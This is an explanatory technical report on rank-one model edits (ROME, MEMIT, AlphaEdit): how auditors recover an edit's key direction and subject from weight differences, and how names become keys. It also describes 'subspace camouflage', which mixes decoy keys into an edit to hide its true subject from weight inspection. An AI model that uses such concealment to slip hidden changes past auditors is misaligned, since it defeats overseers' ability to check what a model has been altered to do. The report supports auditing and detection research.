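# Finding text that triggers a rank-one weight edit, starting from its key direction

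## What a rank-one edit changes and what sets it off

A rank-one edit is a small change to one weight matrix in a language model, usually made to replace a single fact. In the best-known example, the edited model continues "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Researchers split such a fact into a subject ("Eiffel Tower"), a relation ("is located in") and an object ("Rome"). The standard method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it and tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). One edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics card.

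A rank-one matrix equals one column multiplied by one row. Because a rank-one edit has this simple form, anyone who can compare the matrix before and after the edit can work out which internal signal sets it off, but finding the words that produce this signal is much harder.

### The matrix that ROME changes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Information flows only from left to right, so later tokens can't affect the vectors of earlier ones.

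The feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix widens the vector, typically to four times its length, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The nonlinear function σ acts on each number of the widened vector, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original width. Leaving out constant terms, and writing x for the vector that enters the block:

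`k = σ(W_fc x)`, then `output = W k`

The wide vector k is the key, and W is the matrix that ROME edits. Some papers, including *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), call W the down-projection.

The word "key" comes from a view of the block as a memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 inner units per block. The researchers sampled 160 units and collected the passages that activated each one most strongly. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every unit. One unit responded to military passages ending in "base" or "bases". An active unit adds a fixed vector to the block's output, so each unit pairs a pattern in the text with a contribution to the prediction. Geva and colleagues use "key" for a single unit's incoming weights. In work on ROME, and in the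 rest of this report, "key" means the whole vector of unit activations at one token.

ROME also drops the unit-by-unit view and treats the whole matrix W as a linear memory. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already used this idea to edit image generators. Any matrix W turns a vector k into another vector Wk, so one can read it as a table that returns a value v for each key k. In the simplest case, the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Then W can be the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, and multiplying it by k₂ gives exactly v₂, because the dot product of k₂ with itself is one and with every other key is zero.

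Real keys overlap, and there are far more of them than there are perpendicular directions. At best, W minimizes the total squared error between each Wkᵢ and its value vᵢ. Changing one key's value therefore usually disturbs others, and most of the mathematics in ROME serves to limit that disturbance.

### Writing "Rome" into the Eiffel Tower

ROME edits one middle layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) at the last token of the subject's name, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". To choose this location, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens so that GPT-2 XL no longer produced the right answer, then restored selected internal states and measured how far that answer recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most at the subject's last token. Restoring their outputs there raised the probability of the correct object by up to 6.6 percentage points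 on average, against 1.6 for attention.

The key at that token varies somewhat with the words in front of it. To get a key that represents the subject in general, ROME runs the model on N texts that all end in "Eiffel Tower" but start with different random prefixes xⱼ, and takes the average:

`k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + "Eiffel Tower")`

The paper's main text gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The exact number doesn't seem to matter much. Removing the prefixes lowered the overall score on CounterFact, the paper's benchmark of false facts, from 89.2 to 86.1, but using more or longer prefixes made almost no difference.

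ROME then finds a value v* that will yield the new object. With the weights fixed, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes "Rome" a likely continuation of the prompt when it replaces the block's output at "Tower". A second term in the objective penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower. Since k* comes from the subject's name and the random prefixes, the relation and the object enter the edit only through v*.

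The last step puts the pair into the matrix. The new value differs from the old one by r = v* − Wk*, so the change to W, written ΔW, must satisfy ΔW k* = r. Many matrices do, and ROME uses the one that disturbs ordinary keys least, as measured by the average of ‖ΔW k‖² over ordinary text. Finding it requires the covariance matrix C, the average of kkᵀ. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, using all tokens, not just names, in randomly chosen Wikipedia articles.

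The solution is a standard exercise in constrained least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW C = Λk*ᵀ` `for some unknown column Λ, so ΔW must be Λ times the row `k*ᵀC⁻¹`. The requirement ΔW k* = r then fixes Λ. The result, in the notation that Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) use in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, is:

`ΔW = r k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

The edit adds the column r to the block's output. The row `k*ᵀC⁻¹` determines which keys receive it, and the denominator is a number that scales the row so that k* receives exactly r.

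If the row were k* alone, the edit would respond to many unrelated tokens, because their keys share features with k*. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary keys are large and more to unusual ones. Since C is symmetric, the row is the transpose of the vector d = C⁻¹k*, the key direction. Bau and colleagues pointed out that this direction depends only on the chosen key and the general statistics of keys, not on the new value. With the same k*, an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo would have the same d as the one that moves it to Rome.

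### How much of the edit each token receives

Now take any token in any text, with key k, and multiply:

`ΔW k = r (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) = r g(k)`, where `g(k) = d·k / d·k*`

At the edited matrix, the edit only adds a multiple of the vector r to the output, and that multiple is the firing strength, g(k). It is 1 for the averaged key k* and 0 for a key at right angles to d. A token with g = 0.3 gets 30 per cent of r, and a negative g pushes the output the opposite way. The matrix itself has no threshold. Whether 30 per cent of r is enough to change a prediction depends on the later layers and the prompt.

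The formula also gives the expected background noise. The average of (d·k)² over ordinary text is dᵀCd, which equals `k*ᵀC⁻¹k*`. Dividing by (d·k*)² gives an average g² of `1 / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`. The more unusual the subject's key, the less the edit affects other text on average. This helps preserve the model's other facts. It also makes the subject stand out clearly when a search finds it, but most text gives no hint of being close.

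Informal tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J are consistent with this account. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Eiffel Tower edit had no visible effect unless the tokens "Eiffel Tower" appeared in the prompt. After an edit to the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, a prompt that described her through one of her films still produced the old answer. An edit about "cheese" had no effect on "fromage" but sometimes changed the predictions for "cheddar" and other cheeses. Partial firing would explain the effect on other cheeses, but the post reports only output probabilities, not how strongly the edit fired, and its author warns that the results were finicky.

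Even the exact name can fail, as a flaw in the original ROME code showed. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the code mixed two keys. It used the averaged key for the row of ΔW, but the key from the prompt without a prefix in the denominator and in r. The two keys are normally close, but *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J the first token of a text has a very different key from the same token further on. When a one-token subject opened the prompt, the denominator in GPT-2 XL averaged 0.04 instead of 9.60. Such a small denominator magnifies the edit for every other token, and the models collapsed. In the worst case, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from about 69 to more than 26,000.

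Using the averaged key throughout, a version that Gupta and colleagues call r-ROME, removes the collapse but exposes the underlying mismatch. When Yang and colleagues made the same correction, edits to these subjects in GPT-2 XL succeeded on only 5 per cent of prompts that began with the name, but on all of them when random text came first. A trigger is therefore a text with the name in a position where it produces the right key, rather than the name alone. The direction d is the same in both versions of the code, since both take the row from the averaged key.

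### The search problem

The problem is to find, given ΔW and the model, a text in which at least one token has a firing strength near 1. If the original weights are available, subtracting them from the edited weights gives ΔW. If not, singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into rank-one pieces, can sometimes recover an approximation. Either way, the searcher gets d only up to sign and scale, and starts without knowing the subject's key.

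An auditor who has to vouch for a model of unknown history might want to solve this problem. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that editing methods suit malicious actors because they need few resources and are hard to detect, and that people can upload and download altered models without any verification. The auditor may find that one matrix in a downloaded model differs from the public original by a rank-one change. Such a change is plainly deliberate, but the auditor doesn't yet know what it is about.

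The output side of the edit can reveal the new object. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to name that object from the edited weights alone, with average accuracies above 88 per cent on all four models they tested, for relations seen in training. An auditor could learn in this way that the edit promotes "Rome", but would still not know whether it concerns the Eiffel Tower, a politician's birthplace or a company's headquarters. The evidence about the subject lies in the key direction. Sun and colleagues present subject recovery mainly as an attack on privacy, but they also suggest that regulators could use it to check that an edit does what its maker claims.

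A researcher who made the edit already knows its subject, but may search to find out what other text the edit affects. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome and found that mentioning the Louvre then made it complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They also tested facts about neighbouring subjects, which an edit should not change. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the correct object was more likely than the new one in 76 per cent of ordinary prompts, but in only 14 per cent when the edited statement came first. Adding the statement also lowered the unedited model's score, though much less, from 78 to 52 per cent. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports wrong answers in over half of its test cases on GPT-J when the edited subject was in the context.

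The texts in these experiments contained the edited name, and attention could carry its altered output to later words. The experiments don't show which other texts contain a token that triggers the edit, and a benchmark built around the edited name will not find those texts.

Both searchers can check a guess with little compute. A single run of the model on a candidate text gives the key at every token, and the dot product of each key with d gives the firing strength at that token, up to the unknown scale. One run on a 500-token passage therefore tests 500 possible endings of a trigger, each with the preceding text as context. The run can stop at the edited layer. The searcher can use either the original or the edited model, because the keys form before they reach the changed matrix.

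## Reading the key direction out of the weights

The shortest way to find the key direction is to subtract the matrix before the edit from the matrix after it, which gives ΔW. If the edited model derives from a public original, the searcher can download both matrices. Under ROME's formula, every row of ΔW is a multiple of `k*ᵀC⁻¹`, so any nonzero row points along d.

### Subtracting and decomposing

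Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the same direction from all the rows at once, so rounding errors in single rows matter less. Each rank-one piece it produces has the form σuvᵀ, where u is a column of length one, vᵀ is a row of length one, and the singular value σ measures how strong the piece is. The strongest piece comes first. A ROME update has only one piece:

`ΔW = σ u vᵀ`, where `u = r/‖r‖`, `v = d/‖d‖` and `σ = ‖r‖ ‖d‖ / d·k*`

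All other singular values would be zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding leaves small nonzero values in a real file, especially if the publisher stored the weights in 16-bit precision.

A ROME edit is exactly rank one, so keeping only the strongest piece of the weight difference loses nothing. Ordinary training doesn't leave such a clean result. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applies the same two steps to AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and to resist confessing them. Their weight differences are concentrated in a few strong pieces but are not exactly rank one. Keeping only the strongest piece worked well for exposing the behaviour in models trained on synthetic documents, but barely helped in models trained on transcripts.

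Meng and colleagues describe the edited matrix as a map from D-dimensional keys to H-dimensional values. In GPT-2 XL, D is 6,400 and H is 1,600. If W is written so that `output = W k`, the key direction is the right-hand vector v. Some software stores the transpose of W, which makes the key direction u instead. The two vectors are easy to confuse, but in GPT-2 XL the key direction is the one with 6,400 entries.

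Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves ΔW unchanged, so the decomposition can't determine whether the subject's key has a positive or negative dot product with v. It also can't determine the length of d, because ΔW is a column times a row, and doubling the row while halving the column gives the same matrix.

Neither gap prevents the searcher from computing exactly what the edit does to a given token. For a token with key k, the block's output changes by ΔW k = σ(v·k)u, which gives both the sign and the size of the change. But the searcher doesn't know the size of the change at the subject, which is the length of r. Without it, the searcher can rank texts by how strongly they trigger the edit but can't tell whether the best one produces the full change made at the subject or a tenth of it.

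### Undoing the covariance matrix

The direction d isn't the direction of the subject's key, because ROME multiplied k* by C⁻¹ before writing it into the row. Multiplying by C reverses this:

`ΔW C = r k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

The right-hand vector of this product is k* scaled to length one, again up to sign. For a single edit, multiplying v by C works equally well. The searcher can compute C from either copy of the model.

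In GPT-2, the direction of k* usually determines its sign too. The model's nonlinear function never returns less than about −0.17, so any entry of a key with a larger absolute value than this must be positive. The right sign therefore makes the entries of Cv with the largest absolute values positive. This doesn't work for Llama 3, whose feed-forward blocks multiply the nonlinear output by a second signal that can be negative. Sun and colleagues avoid having to choose a sign by taking the absolute value of the cosine when they compare a candidate's key with the recovered one.

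They recover subjects in the same way from MEMIT, a version of ROME that writes many facts at once. If K holds the keys of N edited subjects as columns and R the corresponding changes in output, MEMIT's update is:

`ΔW = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹`

Multiplying the weight change on the right by C cancels the trailing C⁻¹ and leaves rows that are linear combinations of the N keys. The number of nonzero singular values gives N, and the corresponding right singular vectors span the same space as the keys. These vectors don't identify the individual keys, so the searcher has to test how much of a candidate's key lies in that space. When N = 1, the space is a line, and the test becomes the cosine between the candidate's key and k*.

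Estimating C may not need much text. Sun and colleagues used 100,000 Wikipedia samples by default, but on Llama-3-8B-Instruct the success of their attack on MEMIT levelled off at about 100 samples, whether the text came from Wikipedia, WikiText or the Pile, a large mixed collection. One reason this is plausible is that undoing C requires only multiplying by the estimate. A matrix estimated from fewer keys than a key has entries can still multiply a vector, even though it can't be inverted.

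Using an estimate C′ in place of C gives C′d, which equals k* plus an error of (C′ − C)d. Sun and colleagues prove that the right subjects still rank highest if a bound on the angle between C′d and k* is less than half the angle separating those subjects from the other candidates. The error in C′ is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times more text reduces it about tenfold.

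The figure of 100 samples therefore applies to picking names from a list, where the right name can score far enough above the next one to stay first despite a good deal of error in the estimate. A search without a list tries to match k* as closely as possible, so it may well need a better estimate.

AlphaEdit, a later relative of MEMIT, replaces C⁻¹ with a matrix P that removes the directions ordinary keys occupy. For a single-fact edit, the searcher therefore recovers the direction Pk*. The part of k* that P removed is absent from ΔW, and multiplying ΔW by another matrix cannot restore it. Sun and colleagues therefore apply P to each candidate's key before comparing it with the recovered direction. Their attack found the subjects of AlphaEdit edits about as reliably as those of MEMIT edits.

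The other variant, p-ROME, which Gupta and colleagues tested alongside r-ROME, uses the key from the prompt without a prefix throughout, instead of the average over random prefixes. In GPT-2 XL, its edits carried over less well to paraphrases, scoring 88.7 against 95.8 for r-ROME. The vector recovered from a p-ROME edit is the key of the name without any random text in front. The difference between this key and the averaged one matters mainly for the subjects on which the original code collapsed, where Yang and colleagues found the two far apart. A searcher who doesn't know which version made the edit should compute each candidate's key both ways.

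### Three possible targets

The searcher can now score a candidate text by the raw dot product v·k, which needs only ΔW, or by the firing strength g(k), which divides v·k by v·k*. Both scores rank texts in the same order once the sign of v is right, but g also has a scale on which 1 means the full edit. A researcher who made the edit can compute k* and therefore knows this scale exactly. An auditor can approximate it by scaling the direction Cv to the typical length of a name's key at that layer.

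Even at the subject itself, g needn't be exactly 1. Because g is linear in k, its average over the prefixed texts used to compute k* is 1, but its value for a single text can be above or below 1.

The third score is the cosine between k and k*, which measures how similar the two keys are in direction, regardless of length. Computing it requires C. Sun and colleagues use this score to rank candidate names.

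A small example shows how far apart these scores can be. Suppose keys have only two entries, with C = diag(100, 1) and k* = (10, 1). In ordinary text, the first entry is typically about 10 in size and the second about 1. The key direction is d = C⁻¹k* = (0.1, 1), and d·k* = 1 + 1 = 2, so the two entries of k* contribute equally to the edit, although the first is ten times the second.

| Key k | d·k | Firing strength g(k) | Cosine with k* |
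|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the subject | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (12, 0) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.995 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |

The key (12, 0) points in almost the same direction as the subject's key because both have a large first entry. The token receives only 60 per cent of the edit, though, because large first entries are common and C⁻¹ gives them little weight. The key (0, 2) points in a very different direction but receives the full edit, since its second entry is twice the usual size and ROME weighted that direction most heavily. The key (5, 0.5) has the subject's direction at half the length, so it receives half the edit despite a cosine similarity of 1.

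Finding texts that resemble the subject is therefore a different goal from finding texts that trigger the edit. An auditor who wants to know whom or what the edit is about should look for texts whose cosine with k* is high. A researcher looking for side effects needs texts with a high g, because ranking by cosine would miss (0, 2). Using both measures is better still, since a text with g near 1 and a low cosine is probably a trigger that has little to do with the subject.

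Dividing the dot product by the length of k, to stop long keys from scoring highest, is a mistake for either purpose because it gives the cosine of k with d instead of with k*. In the example, (0, 2) scores 0.995 on that measure and the subject only 0.20.

The two-dimensional example exaggerates how strongly the edit fires on ordinary text. The average g² over that text is 1/2, so even random keys fire strongly, which would make the edit useless in a real model. The arithmetic also does not show that any text produces a key like (0, 2), only that a search on g does not penalize such a key.

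### Working without the original matrix

Sometimes the original isn't available, for instance because the publisher trained the model privately and released only the edited version. The searcher has only W + ΔW and can't subtract W to get ΔW. SVD still splits the sum into pieces ordered by strength, but the original matrix has strong pieces of its own, so the edit comes out first only if it is stronger than all of them.

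Youssef and colleagues took ROME edits from ten relations, decomposed the edited matrix and compared its leading rank-one piece with the true update. The cosine similarity between their rows was 0.98 for GPT-2 XL, 0.77 for GPT-J and 0.20 for Llama 3. In GPT-J, the second piece also had a similarity of 0.45. In Llama 3, the second, third and fourth pieces matched the update better than the first, which suggests that the edit is spread over several pieces. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern as GPT-J, with lower similarities.

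These similarities may compare output directions, the counterparts of r, rather than key directions, because in the paper's notation the key multiplies the matrix from the left, so a row has as many entries as the block's output. If the edit is much stronger than everything else in the matrix, both directions should be recovered accurately, but a similarity of 0.98 for one doesn't guarantee 0.98 for the other.

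In another experiment, which is more informative about the key, Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest pieces from the edited matrix and checked whether the model still gave the edited answer. Removing a piece can undo the edit at the subject only if the piece's right-hand vector has a sizeable dot product with the subject's key, k*. Removing one piece cut the share of prompts with the edited answer from 100 to 7 per cent in GPT-2 XL, but left it at 61 per cent in GPT-J, 63 per cent in Qwen2.5 and 95 per cent in Llama 3. Bringing Llama 3 down to 6 per cent required removing 15 pieces.

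For GPT-2 XL, the leading right-hand vector can probably stand in for d. For Llama 3, perhaps 15 directions together contain much of the edit, mixed with whatever they did before the edit. A score based on all 15 would also be high for a lot of ordinary text.

AlphaEdit's changes are even harder to detect. The original answers were recovered best after removing 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, so the leading pieces are of little use for this method.

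Without the original weights to subtract, the searcher must also find the edited layer. In the GPT models, more than 80 per cent of the rows of a ROME update point the same way, so adding the update makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike. Their average pairwise similarity rose more than 175-fold for one relation in GPT-2 XL and more than 25-fold for another in GPT-J, enough to pick out the edited matrix by eye. In Llama 3, about half the rows point in each of two opposite directions, and Youssef and colleagues saw no significant increase in similarity. The key direction is also hardest to recover in Llama 3. Tracking down the original weights is worth considerable effort because subtraction is so exact.

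### Updates that point at decoys

Everything so far assumes that the editor used ROME's formula as published. An editor who expects someone to inspect the weights can choose a different row. Sun and colleagues propose this as a defence, which they call subspace camouflage. It mixes the subject's key with the key of unrelated decoy subjects:

`k̃ = k* + α (‖k*‖ / ‖k_decoy‖) k_decoy`

The number α sets how much decoy goes in. For ROME, k_decoy is the average key of ten real subjects drawn from the same dataset. The update becomes:

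`ΔW = r k̃ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

Multiplying this by k* still gives exactly r, so the edit works on its true subject as before. But someone who subtracts the original weights from the edited ones, decomposes the difference and undoes C now recovers the direction of k̃, which is mostly decoy when α is large.

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a candidate list built from the first 2,000 examples of each dataset. Without camouflage, the true subject of a ROME edit always ranked first. With camouflage at α = 9, its average rank dropped to about 17 on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, while the edit still succeeded in at least 97 per cent of cases. The average ranks come from five runs, with standard deviations of 11 and 20.

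This hides the subject only modestly. Ten decoys ranked ahead of the subject would by themselves push it to eleventh place, and an auditor who examined the top 50 names would usually still see the right one. Camouflage worked better for MEMIT with 100 edits at once, where the average rank went from 51, about the best possible for 100 subjects, to 394 at α = 5.

The auditor can't solve this by analysing ΔW further. A rank-one matrix fixes one row direction and one column direction, and the edit has to satisfy ΔW k* = r, but the auditor knows neither k* nor r. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix with d = (0.1, 1) is a correct edit of the subject (10, 1) with output change r, but it is equally correct as an edit of (0, 2) with the same r, or of (12, 0) with 0.6r. Any key that isn't at right angles to d fits the same matrix, given a suitable output change.

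The earlier choice of (10, 1) relied on the assumption that the editor had chosen the row that disturbs ordinary text least, which makes k* proportional to Cd. Camouflage breaks that assumption without leaving a detectable trace. Sun and colleagues prove that a camouflaged update is identical to an ordinary ROME update for the key k̃ with a rescaled r, and that almost any other key could have been the true one. Knowing r would help, but computing it requires the subject and the new object, which the auditor is trying to find.

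The proofs cover only the weight change, but an auditor can also run the model and look at its answers. Recovering the new object, for example, might rule out some of the names. Looking for the names whose outputs changed most is less promising. Against MEMIT at α = 5, that approach found 3 per cent of the true subjects on CounterFact, down from 66 per cent without camouflage.

The decoys do change the model's output, because they trigger the edit. If the averaged decoy key is as long and as unusual as the subject's key and unrelated to it, its firing strength is α. At α = 9 the decoys would on average receive nine times the change meant for the subject, though any overlap between the keys reduces this. Sun and colleagues measured the damage for MEMIT and found that the edited model correctly answered 51 per cent of prompts about the decoy subjects without camouflage, 43 per cent at α = 3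 and 23 per cent at α = 7. A search that returns the decoys has therefore found real triggers, but an auditor would be wrong to take them for the edited subject.

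## How a subject's name becomes a key

ROME takes the subject's key from the last token of the name. The key at the end of "Eiffel Tower" therefore has to differ from the key at the end of "Tokyo Tower", or an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome would also place Tokyo Tower there. Information about the earlier word can reach "Tower" only through attention, in the layers up to the edited matrix. Which texts trigger an edit depends on how fully those layers have combined the name's tokens.

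### From fragments to one vector

Researchers call this combining step detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early example, a group of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most detailed account in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took English words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and fed them to the model both whole and split into two pieces. At layer 30 of 32, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector of the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

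One experiment located where the pieces meet by copying single internal signals from a successful run into a failed one and measuring how far the result moved towards the successful word. When the two words shared their last piece, as "poor" and "error" do, copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53 per cent of the gap. When the words shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do, copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent, but copying the feed-forward block's output closed 53 per cent. So attention carries a signal about the first piece to the last position, where the feed-forward block merges it with the piece already there.

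Longer words take more layers to assemble. Two-piece words were largely complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying the signal from the first. Among the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, those with rotary position encoding needed one to five layers and those with learned position vectors needed five to ten. GPT-2 models use learned position vectors, but ROME edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18, by which point the model should already have assembled a word of ordinary length.

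This method needs the intact word for comparison, so it can't test names that the tokenizer always splits, which are common subjects of edits. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested such words in *From Tokens to Words* by inserting the vector at a word's last token into a prompt asking Llama-2-7B to repeat the word, then checking whether the model produced all the tokens. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked for 64 per cent of the words, and about 77 per cent worked from at least one layer.

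For names, the evidence is mixed. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies indicating that information about an entity is concentrated in the last token of its name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an average over all the name's tokens identifies the name better than the last token alone, and concludes that the last token doesn't generally encode the whole name. But last-token vectors from middle layers did better than an average of the raw token embeddings, by as much as 64 per cent to 51, so the model does combine the tokens to some extent.

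For a rank-one edit, only the key at the name's last token matters. Information from earlier in the name that hasn't reached that token by the edited layer can't help distinguish the subject from other names with the same ending.

### Single tokens, fragments and common parts

When a common name fits in one token, such as "cheese" in GPT-2, the model doesn't have to combine several tokens to represent it. The preceding text still somewhat affects the name's key, but trying the token in an ordinary sentence should produce a key close to k*.

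A surname like "Mayakovsky" is harder. Its last token is shared with other Russian surnames, so it doesn't identify anyone by itself. Attention brings forward information from the earlier tokens, so a search has to get several tokens right together. A trigger is a sequence of tokens, so even the correct letters may not work if they are split in the wrong place. In Busigin and Pinter's tests, "ad" plus "vanced" led to almost the same predictions as the intact word "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

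The name "University of Washington" and the description "founder of Amazon" both consist of common words, and the last token of each is a familiar name that appears in many texts unrelated to the subject. The key therefore has to reflect the earlier words as well, but early attention may combine whole words less than it combines fragments of a split word. When Busigin and Pinter compared "the cat" with "a cat", copying the layer 1 attention output closed 6 per cent of the gap, against 51 per cent for split words on the same measure. An article adds little to a noun, though, so the figure for "University of Washington" could be much higher.

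The names split into fragments and the names made of common words are both compositional subjects, meaning that no single token produces their key. A search that tries one token at a time can at best find the ending of such a name.

### Three meanings of "rare"

A name is rare in a corpus if it seldom or never occurs in the text the searcher scans. Rarity depends on the corpus as much as on the name, so a well-known person may be missing from a small sample of Wikipedia.

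The tokenizer can also split a name into rare tokens, but the model may still recognise it. Kaplan and colleagues added typos to common words, which usually split them into several tokens. At the best layer, Llama-2-7B still matched about 40 per cent of the misspelled words to the correct ones.

A name can be unfamiliar to the model even if all its tokens are common. Kaplan and colleagues made nonsense words by shuffling the pieces of real ones. A simple classifier using the last token's vector could tell the nonsense words from the real ones with 89 per cent accuracy at layer 13, but hardly at all in the first few layers. The 23 per cent of real words that the model could never repeat may also be unfamiliar to it. A name can also be partly familiar. For example, an edited model seemed to treat the band Anaal Nathrakh as something with a location.

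Each kind of rarity causes a different problem. A scan may never come across a name that is rare in the corpus, and the more tokens a name splits into, the more a search must get right at once. If the model is unfamiliar with a name, it still computes a key, and ROME can still use that key to make an edit, but the key probably depends more on the last few tokens and less on the whole name. None of these studies tested that directly.

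### How much the surrounding sentence matters

Finding the name is enough only if its key stays fairly stable across sentences. The main evidence that it does comes from Sun and colleagues, who put the names of ten famous people, including Marie Curie and Alan Turing, into ten sentence templates about topics such as birthplace, religion and employer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the name's tokens received more than half of the attention in every template. The vectors at the end of each name, at the shallowest layer that MEMIT edits, were also highly similar across templates.

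Their attack is better evidence than high similarity alone, which would prove little if the keys of different people were just as similar. The attack computed every candidate's key in one fixed sentence about the person's mother tongue and ranked the true subject of each ROME edit first, even though the edits concerned many other relations.

However, all ten people are famous, and every template has a clause before the name. The key is least reliable at the start of a text, where Yang and colleagues saw edits to one-token subjects fail in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, though less often in GPT-J. This may be partly because the first token can attend only to itself. Replacing its position vector with the second token's did not fully prevent the collapse, so the position vector isn't the whole explanation.

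Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral largely avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special marker at the start of every text, so the name is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 also had trouble with subjects that end in a full stop, which make up 21 of the 21,919 facts in CounterFact. A searcher should therefore keep the marker and put some ordinary text before each candidate.

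For most subjects, it matters little whether the key is an average or comes from a single prompt. Gupta and colleagues compared r-ROME and p-ROME edits in GPT-J, and both succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time.

Long passages have a larger effect. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) added 512 tokens of unrelated text, had another model rephrase the subject, or shuffled the subject's tokens. They compared keys in Llama 2 using a normalised form of kᵀC⁻¹k*, the product that also determines the firing strength. They separately measured how often ROME edits still worked.

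| Change to the prompt | Similarity to the original key | ROME edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100% |
| 512 tokens of unrelated text | 0.2 to 0.9 | 90% |
| Rephrased subject | mostly below 0.4 | 61% |
| Shuffled subject tokens | mostly below 0.4 | 13% |

These results qualify the claim that context hardly matters, since a long passage can remove more than half of the similarity. But most edits still worked despite this loss, which suggests that a token often needs only part of the full edit to change the answer. A searcher who accepts only a firing strength of almost exactly 1 would miss many working triggers. The results for shuffled tokens also show that the right tokens must be in the right order.

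An edit can also fail in context for reasons unrelated to the key. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT. When nothing came before the prompt, the model gave the edited answer without the old one in 91 per cent of cases. This fell to 73 per cent after a sentence mentioning something closely related to the old object (such as the iPhone, before a question about Tim Cook's employer), and to 46 per cent after a sentence that named the old object itself.

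Sentences naming the new object raised the figure slightly, to 94 per cent. The key might shift a little in all these cases, but a shift away from k* should weaken the edit whichever object the sentence favours. More likely, the context supplies a competing answer in later layers. Firing strength is therefore a better test of whether a text triggers the edit than the model's final answer.

### Other subjects with overlapping keys

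An edit can also fire on subjects that nobody meant to change. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured this for 128 subjects from CounterFact in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Their coefficient p(kᵢ, kⱼ) is how strongly an edit to subject i fires on subject j. Most values were close to zero, but a few pairs of subjects had very high values. Within a model family, values were generally closer to zero in larger models, so an edit to a larger model should affect fewer other subjects.

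The coefficient isn't symmetric, because its denominator comes from the edited subject's key. At layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, an edit to "Mac OS X 10.1" would affect "Windows 8.1" with a strength of 0.94, while an edit to "Windows 8.1" would affect "Mac OS X 10.1" with a strength of 0.82. Editing the subject with the less unusual key has the stronger effect on the other subject.

In GPT-J, six pairs of different subjects had a strength of 1.00 at layer 0. They include Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky; Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud; Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan; and the same two operating systems. The next highest value was 0.13. Hu and colleagues attribute the high values to related content, such as a shared native language.

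A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward block of each layer in parallel, and it adds no position vector to the token embeddings. The key at layer 0 therefore depends only on the last token, so two names with the same last token must have the same key there. This would also account for the sudden drop from 1.00 to 0.13. These pairs show keys before the model has combined information from a name's tokens, so they are a poor guide to ROME edits, which change later layers.

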